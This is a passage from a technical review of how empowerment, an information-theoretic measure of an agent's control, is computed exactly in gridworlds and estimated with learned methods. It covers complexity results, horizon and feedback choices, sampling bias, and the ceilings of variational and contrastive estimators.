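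Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a world. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned so that m conditions, called clauses, all hold. In the world, a clause is chosen at random and hidden from the agent, whose actions then set the variables one by one. The agent passes if its assignment satisfies the chosen clause, and otherwise it enters a permanent dead end. It has to pass m² such trials in a row. If the puzzle has a solution, the agent can repeat it and pass every time. If it has none, every assignment violates at least one clause, so the probability of passing all the trials is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is less than e⁻ᵐ.

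Lusena and colleagues prove their theorem for rewards, but the same world shows that empowerment is hard to compute. Every run ends in one of two states, success or the dead end. The agent can always make failure almost certain by violating a clause in every trial. If the puzzle has a solution, the agent can also choose to succeed, so its empowerment is close to one bit. If there is no solution, the agent nearly always fails whatever it does, so its empowerment is close to zero. With ten clauses, the two values are above 0.999 bits and below 0.001 bits. A fast algorithm that always computed open-loop empowerment to within 0.4 bits would therefore solve all these puzzles, which are among the standard hard problems in computer science.

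This result applies to the worst case. Gridworlds have a lot of structure, and merging rows makes the computation easy on the open slippery floor. An appendix to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) surveys planning without observations and mentions special cases that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. But no general method can compute the exact value in every noisy world without taking exponential time, unless a much larger open problem in computer science has a surprising answer.

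### Shortcuts that give up exactness

When exact methods are too slow, one option is to consider only some of the action sequences. As with Ji and colleagues' sampled policies, the capacity of the smaller table is then only a lower bound on empowerment, no matter how small the capacity gap is.

Salge and colleagues use a simple version of this idea, sparse sampling, for deterministic worlds. They draw random action sequences, count the different end states, and take the logarithm. In their block world, with 12 actions and a horizon of 15, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences, and they sampled 1,000. The method works well if many sequences lead to each end state, but it tends to miss states that few sequences reach. If a random sequence ends in state s' with probability p(s'), then m samples will find about

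S − Σ (1 − p(s'))ᵐ

of the S reachable states.

They tested this in simulations with ten end states, where the true value is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If all ten are equally likely, the formula gives 3.31 bits after 50 samples. If one state has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, it gives only 2.75 bits after 100 samples. The estimate would be far worse for the faulty keypad from the previous section, since a random sample would almost never include the correct code.

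Salge and colleagues found some of these errors useful for controlling an agent. The randomness helps the agent leave a position that is only slightly better than its immediate surroundings. The method also favours end states that the agent can reach by several routes, so the agent is less likely to lose access to them if one route is blocked. In a reference value, however, these errors would understate the empowerment of some states. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* proposes replacing random sampling with UCT, a tree-search method that concentrates on promising branches. This may find more of the reachable states with the same amount of computation, but the number found is still only a lower bound on the number reachable.

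Impoverished empowerment builds long action sequences from a selection of short ones. As Salge, Glackin and Polani describe it in their introduction to the field, the method first examines all sequences of a manageable length and keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment. It then repeats the process from where those sequences end. With two blocks of five steps and 20 sequences kept after the first, for example, it would examine 3,125 + 20 × 3,125 = 65,625 five-step sequences instead of 9.8 million ten-step ones. A little noise improves the selection by favouring sequences whose results overlap less and so spread further apart. The method can still discard a sequence that looks unpromising after five steps but would have led somewhere valuable after ten.

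Mohamed and Rezende describe a sampled version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that also works in noisy worlds. It draws a set of action sequences, simulates several outcomes for each, and estimates every D from those outcomes. These estimates contain random errors, and the maximisation tends to favour sequences whose D is overestimated. The result can therefore be above or below the true capacity.

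Continuous worlds, such as robot simulators, have infinitely many states and actions, so researchers often replace the channel with a simpler one. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) treat the outcomes as normally distributed, so they can use a formula where earlier work needed repeated sampling. In their test on a simulated pendulum, empowerment was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still, as expected. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) approximates the effect of small actions as linear and adds artificial noise to the agent's sensors, because a continuous channel without noise could carry unlimited information. A standard formula then gives the capacity, but the number of bits depends on how much noise the researchers add. Neither approximation guarantees an upper or a lower bound on the original channel's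 capacity, and an estimator may agree with one of them only because it makes the same assumptions.

### Longer horizons can make a worse test

A longer horizon makes the exact value more expensive, and past a certain point it also makes it less useful for testing estimators. In the dry 5 × 5 room, the difference between the centre and the corner changes as follows:

| Horizon | Cells reachable from the corner | Cells reachable from the centre | Difference in bits |
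|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 10 | 21 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 15 | 25 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 19 | 25 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 22 | 25 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 24 | 25 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 25 | 25 | 0.00 |

The difference is largest at horizon 2, where the table for one cell has 25 rows. At horizon 8 the table has 390,625 rows, and the empowerment of every cell is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits. An estimator that always returned that value would be exactly right at horizon 8, even if it had learned only the number of cells in the room and not how the agent moves between them.

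Salge, Glackin and Polani call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one state to another. Klyubin and colleagues' 10 × 10 maze approaches this limit at a fairly short horizon. At a horizon of five, its values range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. At ten, the best cell scores 6.41 bits, because the agent can reach 85 of the 100 cells from there. The maximum possible is 6.64 bits. The landscape also becomes flat if the agent's sensors record too much. If the end state recorded every action the agent took, each sequence would have a different result, and every cell in the dry room would score n × log₂ 5 bits.

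Very short horizons have a similar problem in large rooms. In an empty 20 × 20 room with a horizon of five, the walls do not affect the 100 cells that are at least five steps from all of them. These cells make up a quarter of the room, and they all score 5.93 bits. With a horizon of one, an agent in the middle of a 3 × 3 room scores the same as one in an open field.

In deterministic worlds, this is easy to check before running a test, because a breadth-first search gives the exact landscape at every horizon within seconds. A researcher can then choose a horizon at which the values differ widely. Noise can also preserve some differences at long horizons. On the slippery floor, an agent that starts in the centre can be certain of ending there by staying put, but no sequence of actions, however long, is certain to take an agent from a corner to the centre.

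## What exactly is the exact value a value of?

Most of the exact values above share one definition, in which the agent chooses its whole action sequence in advance, the outcome is its state after exactly n steps, and the source distribution is optimal. Other researchers also use the term empowerment when they let the agent react along the way, record its whole route, stop it at a random time, or measure how it actually behaves. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that the original definition applies to agents that cannot react, and starts instead from a later one that allows feedback. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) restates a still more general form, in which empowerment has a definite value only once the user specifies one time window for the actions and another for the observations.

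These choices can change the empowerment value by several bits. If an estimator and its reference use different definitions, their values can differ even when the estimator is accurate, or agree by coincidence.

### Reacting on the way

Suppose an agent's first step takes it at random into a left or right room, whatever action it chooses. Each room has two buttons, A and B. In the left room, A sends the agent to a red cell and B sends it to a blue one. In the right room, the buttons' effects are swapped.

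An open-loop agent has to choose its button before it knows which room it will be in. If it chooses A, it ends on red half the time and on blue half the time, and the same is true of B. Every row of the table is identical, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. A closed-loop agent sees the room first, so it can follow the plan "A on the left, B on the right", which always leads to red, or the opposite plan, which always leads to blue. Its empowerment is 1 bit. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, and Blahut–Arimoto computes both values correctly. The tables differ because the first has one row per action sequence and the second has one row per plan.

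The agent's initial knowledge matters in the same way. If it begins in one of the two rooms, its empowerment is 0 bits when it cannot tell which room it is in and 1 bit when it can. Salge, Glackin and Polani give the general rule that knowing more about the current state can raise average empowerment but never lower it.

The 2013 introduction to empowerment suggests that feedback during the sequence would make little difference in most scenarios and would make the computation much harder. Feedback makes no difference in a deterministic room, because the agent can predict every cell it will pass through and learns nothing by looking. The open-loop and closed-loop values are therefore equal at a fixed horizon, so a test in such a room cannot reveal whether an estimator handles feedback correctly.

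*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a gridworld where feedback makes a large difference. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate, like those of a chessboard, between cells where only "left" and "right" are safe and cells where only "up" and "down" are safe. Any other action, including staying put, sends the agent to a corner from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was.

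An agent that observes its position as it moves can cross the square safely indefinitely, but one that cannot observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. If safe moves work 80% of the time, a fixed sequence of six actions from the middle of the square has at most a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of avoiding the trap. Gregor and colleagues used Blahut–Arimoto to compute the exact open-loop values for horizons from one to six. Inside the square the values were low and fell as the horizon grew, so an agent that maximised open-loop empowerment would stay in the corridor.

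Gregor and colleagues say that closed-loop empowerment grows quadratically with the number of steps. This has to refer to the number of reachable states, because the number of cells within n steps grows roughly as n², while its logarithm grows much more slowly. They supported the claim with reasoning and with trained policies, which learned to reach different parts of the square, but they did not compute an exact closed-loop value. So the experiment has an exact reference only for open-loop empowerment, which falls.

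They also trained open-loop and closed-loop agents in ordinary grids where random pushes move the agent after each step. In a 10 × 10 room with 10 steps, the learned values corresponded to about 3.7 distinguishable states without feedback and 12.6 with it. In a 25 × 25 world of four rooms with 25 steps, they corresponded to 4.7 and 45.9 states, or about 2.2 and 5.5 bits. These figures are estimates too, and *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that randomness in the environment biases this algorithm's internal reward, which can make it settle on suboptimal policies. The gap is still so wide that an open-loop reference would be useless for checking the closed-loop agent, because the agent's estimate could be 3 bits above the open-loop value and still be below the true closed-loop value.

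### The end state or the whole route

The second choice is what to record as the outcome. In the two rooms with reversed buttons, suppose the record includes the room as well as the final colour. An observer who sees "left, red" then knows that the agent pressed A, and "right, red" means that it pressed B. The open-loop value is now 1 bit, although the agent still cannot choose which colour it ends on. An observer can work out the agent's action afterwards, but that is less than most people mean by control.

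With a different pair of rooms, the value depends on whether the outcome includes the room, even for an agent that can see which room it is in. The buttons still work in the left room, but in the right room both lead to red. If the outcome is only the final colour, the value is 0.32 bits, because red might mean that the agent chose it or that the buttons had no effect. The probabilities are the same as in the "stay" and "go" example. If the outcome also includes the room, the value is 0.5 bits, because the agent's choice conveys one bit in the half of cases where the buttons work.

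| World, two steps | Open loop, end state | Open loop, whole route | Closed loop, end state | Closed loop, whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons reversed on the right | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Buttons without effect on the right | 0.32 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Centre of the dry 5 × 5 room | 3.70 bits | 4.64 bits | 3.70 bits | 4.64 bits |

Combining feedback with a whole route requires some care, because ordinary mutual information can then mistake observation for influence. Imagine that the first state is random and the second simply repeats it, whatever the agent does. If the agent's second action copies the first state, its actions share 1 bit with the final state, and yet it has influenced nothing. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, therefore brought directed information into the study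 of empowerment. The information theorist James Massey had introduced it in 1990 for channels with feedback:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t = 1 to n.

Each term of the directed information measures how much information the actions so far provide about the next state beyond what the earlier states already provide. Both terms are zero in the copying example. For an agent that does not react to what it sees, directed information equals the ordinary mutual information between its actions and the route.

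The other solution is to use whole plans as inputs. The plan is chosen before the agent starts, so the choice cannot depend on anything that happens later, and ordinary mutual information is safe to use.

These two treatments of feedback can give different values even when both are meant to measure the end state. Capdepuy's formula for the end state conditions on the intermediate state, as if the observer knew it. In the world where the buttons have no effect on the right, this formula gives 0.5 bits, while a table with one row per plan gives 0.32 bits. The label "closed-loop, end state" therefore doesn't specify which value is the reference.

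When the route is recorded, the value in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of different routes. In the dry 5 × 5 room, 25 two-step routes start from the centre and end in only 13 cells, while 11 start from a corner and end in 6. At eight steps, the end-state values are equal everywhere, but the route values still differ, with 241,513 routes (17.88 bits) from the centre and 62,309 (15.93 bits) from the corner. Most of those bits distinguish different ways of reaching the same cell. Salge, Glackin and Polani call the interpretation of this version "slightly subtle", since it partly measures how varied the action sequences are.

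Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop value over whole routes in their work on human power. They choose it because it is at least as large as each of the other three values in the table, since the agent may react but doesn't have to, and the route includes the end state. It is likely to be higher than an older open-loop figure.

### A fixed horizon or a random stopping time

Many methods that learn skills do not use a fixed number of steps. After each step the agent stops with some small probability, and the outcome is wherever it is at that moment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues define the outcome this way. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the probability that the recorded state is s is

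(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ p(sₜ = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

With γ = 0.95 the agent takes 19 steps on average, but one time in 20 it stops before it has moved at all.

The effect of a random stopping time is easy to calculate in a simple case. An agent has K exits, and each always leads to a different cell that the agent cannot leave. At any fixed horizon of one step or more, its empowerment is log₂ K. With a random stopping time it is γ log₂ K, because the agent sometimes stops at the start, where its position gives no information about the exit it would have taken. For four exits, empowerment is 2 bits with a fixed horizon, 1.9 bits with γ = 0.95, and 1 bit with γ = 0.5.

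No fixed horizon reproduces the random one. In the dry 5 × 5 room, every cell has 4.64 bits at a fixed horizon of 19. Ji and colleagues' map of the same kind of room with γ = 0.95, which also averages 19 steps, still peaks in the middle, because an agent starting in a corner spends more of its time travelling to its destination. The discount factor can also move the peak. In their world of two areas joined by a door, values with γ = 0.5 are high both at the door and in the middle of each area, while with γ = 0.95 they are highest around the door. A learned estimator that stops at random could therefore rank cells correctly and still differ from a fixed-horizon reference on which cell is best.

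### What an agent could do and what it does

Channel capacity measures potential empowerment, the most influence available from a state, whereas effective empowerment depends on how the agent actually behaves. Capdepuy likewise distinguishes potential from actual information flow. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a hiker on a summit with many paths down has high potential empowerment. Taking different paths on different days gives the hiker high effective empowerment.

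In the corner of the dry room, the potential value is the familiar 1.58 bits. The effective value is 1.37 bits for an agent that chooses each action with equal probability, and 0 for an agent that always goes up. All three numbers are correct. If the inputs, outcome and timing are the same, the effective value can never exceed the potential value, but it can be as low as 0.

Computing an exact effective value takes no maximisation. A program evaluates the mutual information once from the transition table and the agent's action probabilities, which takes much less computation than finding a capacity. But nobody knows these probabilities for people, so Ellis and colleagues relied on a language model's predictions instead.

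The term *effective* also doesn't specify what the input is. Ellis and colleagues consider how a person's next action influences a later state, assuming the person behaves as usual in between. On this measure, a commuter who takes either of two streets but always arrives at the same office has an effective value of zero an hour ahead, even if they could have gone somewhere else. Ji and colleagues use whole skills as inputs, all equally likely. A trained set of skills can still reach the potential value. In the corner, three skills that go up, go right and stay put give the full 1.58 bits.

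The distinction between potential and effective empowerment matters because most of the large-scale work concerns the effective kind. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adopted the word "effective" to mark the difference. According to Ji and colleagues, skill-learning methods for high-dimensional continuous environments also maximise effective empowerment, and nobody has yet maximised potential empowerment there at scale. Song and colleagues, who checked their estimator for language-model agents against a gridworld, also measure effective empowerment, so the right reference for their estimates is an exact value computed from the agent's own action frequencies. A Blahut–Arimoto value would be too high as a reference even if the estimator were perfect.

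### When someone else is acting too

A person's empowerment also depends on what everyone else in the environment does. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' model, a human and a robot act at the same time, and the human's channel is what remains after averaging over the robot's choices:

p(s' | s, a_h) = Σ π_r(a_r | s) p(s' | s, a_h, a_r),

where a_h is the human's action, a_r the robot's, and π_r the robot's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action in each state.

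Suppose a staircase light has two switches, and pressing either one toggles it. A person decides whether to press one, and at the same moment an assistant may press the other. If the assistant never presses, the person has 1 bit of control over the light. If it presses at random one time in ten, they have 0.53 bits, and if it presses at random half the time, they have none. If it always presses, they again have 1 bit, because they can take its press into account. The wiring is the same in all four cases, so the exact value for the person at this switch depends on how the assistant behaves.

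If the assistant keeps learning, a reference value computed for last week's policy may be wrong for this week's, so the table used in a test has to reflect the assistant's policy at the time. If the assistant also remembers earlier steps, its memory has to be part of the state, which enlarges the table further.

The same applies to people the assistant is not trying to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a bystander whose actions lead to different futures under a reference policy that gives no assistance, but to the same future when a trained assistant is helping someone else. It defines disempowerment as the bystander's loss of influence from the first case to the second. Measuring this loss requires two values for the same bystander in the same state, one under each policy, and an error in either value carries over into the difference.

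### Why closed-loop values are hard to compute

The number of plans grows far faster than the number of action sequences. On the slippery floor, an agent at the centre of the 5 × 5 room has 25 open-loop sequences of two steps, but 105 plans if it can react to whether its first move worked. With three steps there are 125 sequences and 44,205 plans, and with four steps there are 625 sequences and about 7.4 billion plans. A program can merge or discard many of these plans, but plain enumeration, which works for open-loop values up to a horizon of about eight, fails for plans longer than three steps.

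With a random stopping time, there are up to |A|^|S| policies, which is why Ji and colleagues sampled them. Their method uses the fact that the policies' achievable distributions over stopping cells form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners come from policies that never randomise, and every other distribution is a weighted average of corners. Yang and colleagues proved that leaving out rows that are averages of other rows doesn't change the capacity.

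They use random rewards to find corners of the set of achievable distributions. Expected reward is linear in the distribution, so the achievable distribution that maximizes it is practically always a single corner, and a convex solver can find it. They drew 500 random rewards per starting cell in the plain room and 1,000 in a version with a key to pick up.

It is hard to tell how far the resulting lower bound lies below the true value. Random rewards tend to find corners that are best for many rewards, and may miss one that is best for only a few. Ji and colleagues prove that the true value equals the largest divergence of any achievable distribution from the best possible mixture. A missing policy therefore has a D higher than the capacity found so far, just as a missing action sequence does. But D is a curved function with many peaks on the polytope, so finding its maximum is much harder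 than maximising a reward. Doubling the number of draws and checking whether the value rises is a sensible precaution, but an unchanged value doesn't prove that no policy is missing.

A learned value slightly above the reference is therefore not necessarily an overestimate. If the learned value is itself a reliable lower bound, the estimator may have found a policy that the 500 draws missed.

The whole-route version is surprisingly easy by comparison. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, showed that directed information from actions to routes splits into the information gained in one step plus the average value of the next state:

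V(s) = I(A; S' | s) + Σ p(s' | s) V(s').

Such a recursion works here because routes that differ in their first step remain distinct, whereas different first steps can lead to the same end state. Tiomkin and Tishby extend Blahut–Arimoto to use it. The update for each action uses D(a) plus the average value of the states the action leads to, which favours actions that have distinctive outcomes or lead to states where the agent has more influence. The added term is linear in the source probabilities, so the function stays concave. For a fixed number of steps, a program can work backwards from the last step, computing upper and lower bounds at each stage. For ten steps in the 5 × 5 room, this takes 250 tables of five rows each, instead of one table with 9.8 million rows per starting cell.

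They tested the method on choosing where to put a firehouse in a gridworld city. The map of directed information resembled the map of average shortest distances to all other blocks, and in the city without walls the best block was the same on both maps. They stopped iterating when the value changed by less than one part in a million, but as with the keypad door, a small change does not limit the error. The method can provide an exact closed-loop reference in a noisy world with little computation, as long as the estimator being tested also measures whole routes.

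### When the table itself comes from counts

Sometimes the transition probabilities are unknown, even in a small world, and the reference uses observed frequencies instead. The resulting plug-in estimate tends to be too high.

Chance makes actions look more different from one another than they are. Suppose five actions have the same effect, scattering the agent over 25 cells, so true empowerment is zero. After 40 tries of each action, the five sets of end cells will still differ by chance, and the algorithm will count those differences as control.

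The size of the bias follows from a standard approximation for entropy. If a cell has probability p, its observed frequency in N samples varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The function −p ln p is curved downwards, with second derivative −1/p, so this variation lowers its average by about (1 − p)/(2N). Summed over r possible values, the plug-in entropy is too low by

(r − 1)/(2N),

in natural units. Mutual information is H(A) + H(S') − H(A, S'). The joint entropy has |A| × |S'| possible values and so suffers the largest reduction, and it enters with a minus sign. The total bias is

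[−(|A| − 1) − (|S'| − 1) + (|A||S'| − 1)] / (2N) = (|A| − 1)(|S'| − 1)/(2N).

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. Bâ (2026) derives the same formula in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*. With five actions, 25 outcomes and 200 samples, the formula gives 4 × 24 / (400 × 0.693), or about 0.35 bits. That is larger than the 0.21 bits an estimator loses in the corner of the dry room by failing to find the best source. The figure is rough, because the approximation assumes many samples and here 200 are spread over 125 combinations. The simulations in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* also show an upward bias that shrinks with more samples and grows with more categories.

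The formula also assumes that every combination of action and next state can occur. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) uses (|A| − 1)(|S'| − 1) only when all combinations appear in the data, and in most gridworlds the great majority are impossible. On a dry floor, a single try of each action gives the true table, and the bias is zero. At the centre of the slippery room, each move has only two possible results, and the bias is about 0.01 bits with 40 tries of each action and the actions used equally. The bias is a serious problem in worlds where an action can have many results, which is also where Blahut–Arimoto is most needed.

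Maximising over the source makes matters worse, if anything. Suppose the program has tried each action a set number of times, so that the observed frequencies are right on average. For any fixed source, mutual information is a convex function of the transition probabilities, so random errors in the table raise its average value. The algorithm then picks the source that maximises mutual information for the estimated table, errors included. Whatever the world, the expected capacity of an estimated table is therefore never below the true capacity.

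The capacity gap does not reveal this bias. A run can end with a gap of 10⁻⁶ bits and still be wrong by 0.35 bits, because the gap bounds only the numerical error for the table the algorithm was given. The bias also varies across states because it is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so states that the agent rarely visited look more empowered than they are.

More data reduces the bias, but the number of samples needed grows quickly if a program counts the results of whole sequences. With two steps there are 25 sequences, and keeping the bias at 0.35 bits takes 1,200 samples per starting cell instead of 200. Counting single steps and multiplying the estimated probabilities is better, because every sequence that passes through a cell then uses the same data. Another option is to subtract the estimated bias. Bâ proves that this doesn't change the spread of the estimate in large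 samples, but the proof covers mutual information under a given source, not the maximum that Blahut–Arimoto finds.

Computing an exact value for a continuous world also requires choosing a resolution. *Single-cell measurement quality in bits* applies Blahut–Arimoto to biological measurements sorted into bins, and notes that too few bins make the calculated capacity too low and too many make it too high. Researchers usually look for a range of bin counts over which the result hardly changes. The same problem arises when a robot simulator is divided into cells to provide a reference value.

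Using the same recorded data for the reference and the learned estimator is especially risky. Both values may then include the same chance patterns as if they were control, and their agreement would show only that they came from the same samples. In a simulator, a researcher can avoid this by drawing fresh samples for the reference or, better, by reading the transition probabilities from the simulator's rules.

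## How do learned estimators produce a value, and where can each go wrong?

Counting outcomes works only when an agent often returns to the same states. An agent that sees camera images or web pages may never get the same observation twice, which makes counts useless. Learned estimators fit a model, usually a neural network, that generalizes from one state to similar ones. They differ in what the model predicts, and that choice largely determines whether the estimate can be too low, too high, or either.

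### A lower bound from a decoder

The most common approach starts from the action side of mutual information:

I(A; S' | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S', s).

The estimator chooses its own source distribution, so it can calculate the first term. The second is the uncertainty about the actions that remains once the end state is known. It depends on the true posterior p(a | s', s), which is unknown. Mohamed and Rezende replace this posterior with a neural network q(a | s', s), the decoder, trained to guess the action sequence from the start and end states. The decoder's average score is

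−E[log₂ q(a | s', s)] = H(A | S', s) + E[KL(p(a | s', s) ‖ q(a | s', s))].

An imperfect decoder therefore makes the actions look more uncertain than they are, by exactly its average divergence from the true posterior. A divergence cannot be negative, so

I(A; S' | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a | s', s)].

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this variational lower bound in 2003. Its right-hand side is the function F from the derivation of Blahut–Arimoto, with a network in place of the table of guesses.

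The bound is convenient because it depends on the transition probabilities only through an average, which can be estimated from recorded transitions. Training the decoder is ordinary supervised learning, with the two states as input and the actions as the target.

A forward model, which predicts the next state from the action, can also produce an estimate, but it needs a second model that predicts the next state without the action. Errors in the first model lower the estimate and errors in the second raise it, so the result is no longer a bound. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the decoder's task is usually easier. In its gridworld, only one action explains a move between two neighbouring cells, while an agent in the central cell may move to any of four others.

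Evaluating the bound also requires knowing the entropy H(A | s). Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that this entropy is often unknown. It is usually unknown for recordings of people. Fitting a second model to their actions does not restore the guarantee, because an imperfect model overstates the entropy and so raises the estimate.

### Where the missing bits go

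Let I be the mutual information that the learned source really produces, and B the value of the bound for the learned decoder, averaged over all possible transitions. The total error then splits into three parts:

C − reported value = (C − I) + E[KL(p ‖ q)] + (B − reported value).

The source shortfall, C − I, and the decoder's average divergence are never negative. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the same ordering for a decoder and a policy, with the bound below the information under the current policy and that information below empowerment. The remaining part covers sampling, incomplete training and any shortcut in reading out the number, and it can be positive or negative.

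The centre of the dry 5 × 5 room at a horizon of two shows all three. A uniform source lowers the estimate by 0.16 bits there, because too many sequences lead back to the starting cell. If the decoder also gives only 90% of its probability to the correct posterior and spreads the other 10% evenly over all 25 sequences, the estimate falls by another 0.14 bits.

| Quantity at the centre | Value |
|---|---|
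| Capacity | 3.70 bits |
| Mutual information of a uniform source | 3.54 bits |
| Bound with the vague decoder | 3.40 bits |
| Average over 100 fresh transitions | 3.40 bits, typically off by 0.07 either way |

In a gridworld, a researcher can compute every line of this table. Blahut–Arimoto gives the capacity, a single evaluation of the mutual information gives the second line, and summing the decoder's scores over the transition table gives the third. The researcher can therefore locate an error as well as measure it, which is useful because two estimators that both give 3.40 bits may need different repairs.

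Some decoder error comes from the network's structure, and more training will not remove it. Mohamed and Rezende's decoder predicts the actions one after another, each from the start state, the end state and the previous action. That is enough for two steps. At their horizon of five, ten orderings of the moves lead to a cell three steps to the right and two up, and predicting the next move well requires the number of steps to the right that remain. A decoder that, of the earlier moves, uses only the most recent loses at least 1.35 bits on this cell if the source uses all ten orderings equally.

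The source can work around this by always reaching the cell with alternating right and up moves. Each move then determines the next, and the decoder loses nothing. A limited decoder can therefore still produce the right number of bits, but with a source very different from the one Blahut–Arimoto finds. Training is not guaranteed to find such a source, because the proof that the updates cannot get stuck assumes a decoder that can take any form.

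Sampling can even push the estimate above capacity. The bound holds on average for fresh transitions, but not for those used to train the decoder. If the training data contain 13 transitions from the centre, each ending in a different cell, a large network can memorise which sequence led to which cell and identify all 13 correctly. With a uniform source, the estimate is then log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, nearly one bit above capacity. Scoring the decoder on transitions it has not seen avoids this overestimate.

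### A read-out that can exceed the truth

Mohamed and Rezende report the value of a state as ln Z / β, in natural units, rather than the bound itself. Here β is an inverse temperature, and Z is the sum of exp(β u(a)) over all sequences a, where u(a) is the average of ln q(a | s', s) over the states s' that a leads to. For a fixed decoder q, the best source gives each sequence a probability proportional to exp(β u(a)).

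Computing Z directly would require listing every sequence, which the method is meant to avoid, so it trains two more networks instead. One outputs h(a | s), a proper probability distribution that approximates the best source, and the other outputs a single number ψ(s) for each state. Training minimises the squared difference between β ln q(a | s', s) and ln h(a | s) + ψ(s). If the fit is perfect, ψ(s) equals ln Z. The reported empowerment is ψ(s)/β.

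This makes the estimate very cheap, since one pass through a network gives the value of a state. It also gives up the guarantee. Squared error penalises a ψ that is too high no more than one that is too low. For a given h, the best-fitting ψ is

ψ = ln Z + KL(b ‖ h) − KL(b ‖ ω),

where b is the distribution of action sequences in the training data and ω is the exact best source. The read-out overshoots whenever the training data are closer to the best source than to h.

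The temperature also affects the value. Mohamed and Rezende limit the entropy of the source because the maximisation can otherwise diverge. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, explain that with this way of training, optimising the source alone would make it as random as possible. The limit enters the objective as a factor β, which changes the weight of the entropy relative to the decoder's score. Only β = 1 gives the original bound. At the centre of the dry room, with a perfect decoder, the maximum is 3.70 bits for β = 1, 1.85 bits for β = 2, and 8.27 bits for β = ½. The last figure cannot be an amount of influence, because naming one of the 25 sequences takes only 4.64 bits. Anyone comparing such a value with an exact one in bits needs to know β.

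Karl and colleagues avoid the regression by using a differentiable model of the dynamics, learned from data if necessary. They sample actions from the current source, the model predicts the next state, and the decoder infers the action. Because every step is differentiable, a single optimisation can adjust the source and the decoder together. The reported value is an average of ln q − ln ω, where ω is now the learned source. This value is still a lower bound, but on the capacity of the model's channel. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, the estimate can exceed the agent's real empowerment even when the decoder is perfect.

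### Contrastive estimates and their ceiling

Guessing a whole action sequence, or predicting a whole image, is hard. Contrastive estimation sets an easier task. The model sees the current state and action together with K candidate futures, one of which really followed while the others are decoys from elsewhere in the data. It scores each candidate, and training rewards a high score for the real future relative to the rest. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the loss that most of this work uses, called InfoNCE. For each example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real future, and the estimate is

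I ≥ log₂ K − average loss.

The loss cannot fall below zero, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K, however much influence the agent has. With K = 8 candidates, the limit is three bits. The original derivation used an approximation, but Poole and colleagues proved that the inequality holds without it.

Even below the ceiling the estimate falls short, because a decoy sometimes matches the real future. At the centre of the dry room, with the best source and a horizon of two, the agent ends in each of 13 cells equally often. Every decoy drawn from those outcomes therefore has a one in 13 chance of being the right cell, and a perfect model can only split its guess between the matching candidates. Averaging over the possible numbers of matches gives the largest value InfoNCE can return:

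| Candidates K | Ceiling log₂ K | Best possible estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.00 bits | 2.51 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 16 | 4.00 bits | 3.06 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 64 | 6.00 bits | 3.56 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 256 | 8.00 bits | 3.67 bits | 3.70 bits |

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues from this kind of shortfall that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information at any finite K. Its formula for the size of the shortfall seems too pessimistic, though. If four equally likely actions each lead to a different state, the true value is two bits. With four candidates, the formula limits the estimate to 1.19 bits, but a perfect model reaches 1.32. The paper's broader conclusion does not depend on the formula.

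Other neural estimators have no such ceiling, but Poole and colleagues show that the lower bounds among them tend to vary a lot from sample to sample. One popular method, MINE, takes the logarithm of a sampled average, so its output is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The number of samples also limits how large a value anyone can certify with any estimator.

### Subtracting two scores

Song and colleagues train EELMA, their estimator for language-model agents, with InfoNCE, but compute the estimate from the scores instead of the loss. A pretrained language model turns each observation into a short vector, so two descriptions of the same position, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", can get similar vectors, whereas a counting method would treat them as different states. However, the representation can also merge states that really differ, which hides some of the agent's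 influence.

EELMA computes two scores for each future observation, one from the current observation and action, the other from the current observation alone. After training they are approximately

score with action ≈ log [P(future | observation, action) / P(future)] + C₁

score without action ≈ log [P(future | observation) / P(future)] + C₂.

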